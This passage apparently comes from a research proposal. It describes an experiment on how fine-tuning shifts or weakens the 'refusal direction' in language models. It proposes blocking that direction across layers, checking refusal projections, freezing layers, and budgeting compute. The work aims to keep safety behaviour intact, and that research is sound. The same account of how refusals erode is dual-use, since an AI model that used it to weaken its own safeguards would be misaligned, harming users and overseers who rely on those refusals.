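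The refusal direction may change during training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position at which researchers find it. Re-estimating the direction throughout training may not solve the problem, because *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that re-estimated directions were unstable and used a fixed one instead. A practical compromise would be to block the original direction in every layer and look for a new one after training.

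Even with the block, later layers could also receive altered inputs and write a weaker refusal signal with weights that haven't changed along *r*. The experimenter would therefore need to measure the refusal projection on harmful requests after training. If it had still fallen, a weak result would show only that the block had failed. Training might also weaken refusals through other refusal directions. To prevent this, the experimenter could block several directions together and compare the result with blocking an equally large control subspace.

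The same design could test the late-layer account by freezing the last few layers in one condition and the same number of earlier layers in another. The main experiment would need little compute by the standards of this field. Two datasets, five control directions and five random seeds come to 70 runs. At 25 steps each, as in He and colleagues' standard setting, that is 1,750 training steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used 6,250 for a single run of Qwen3.
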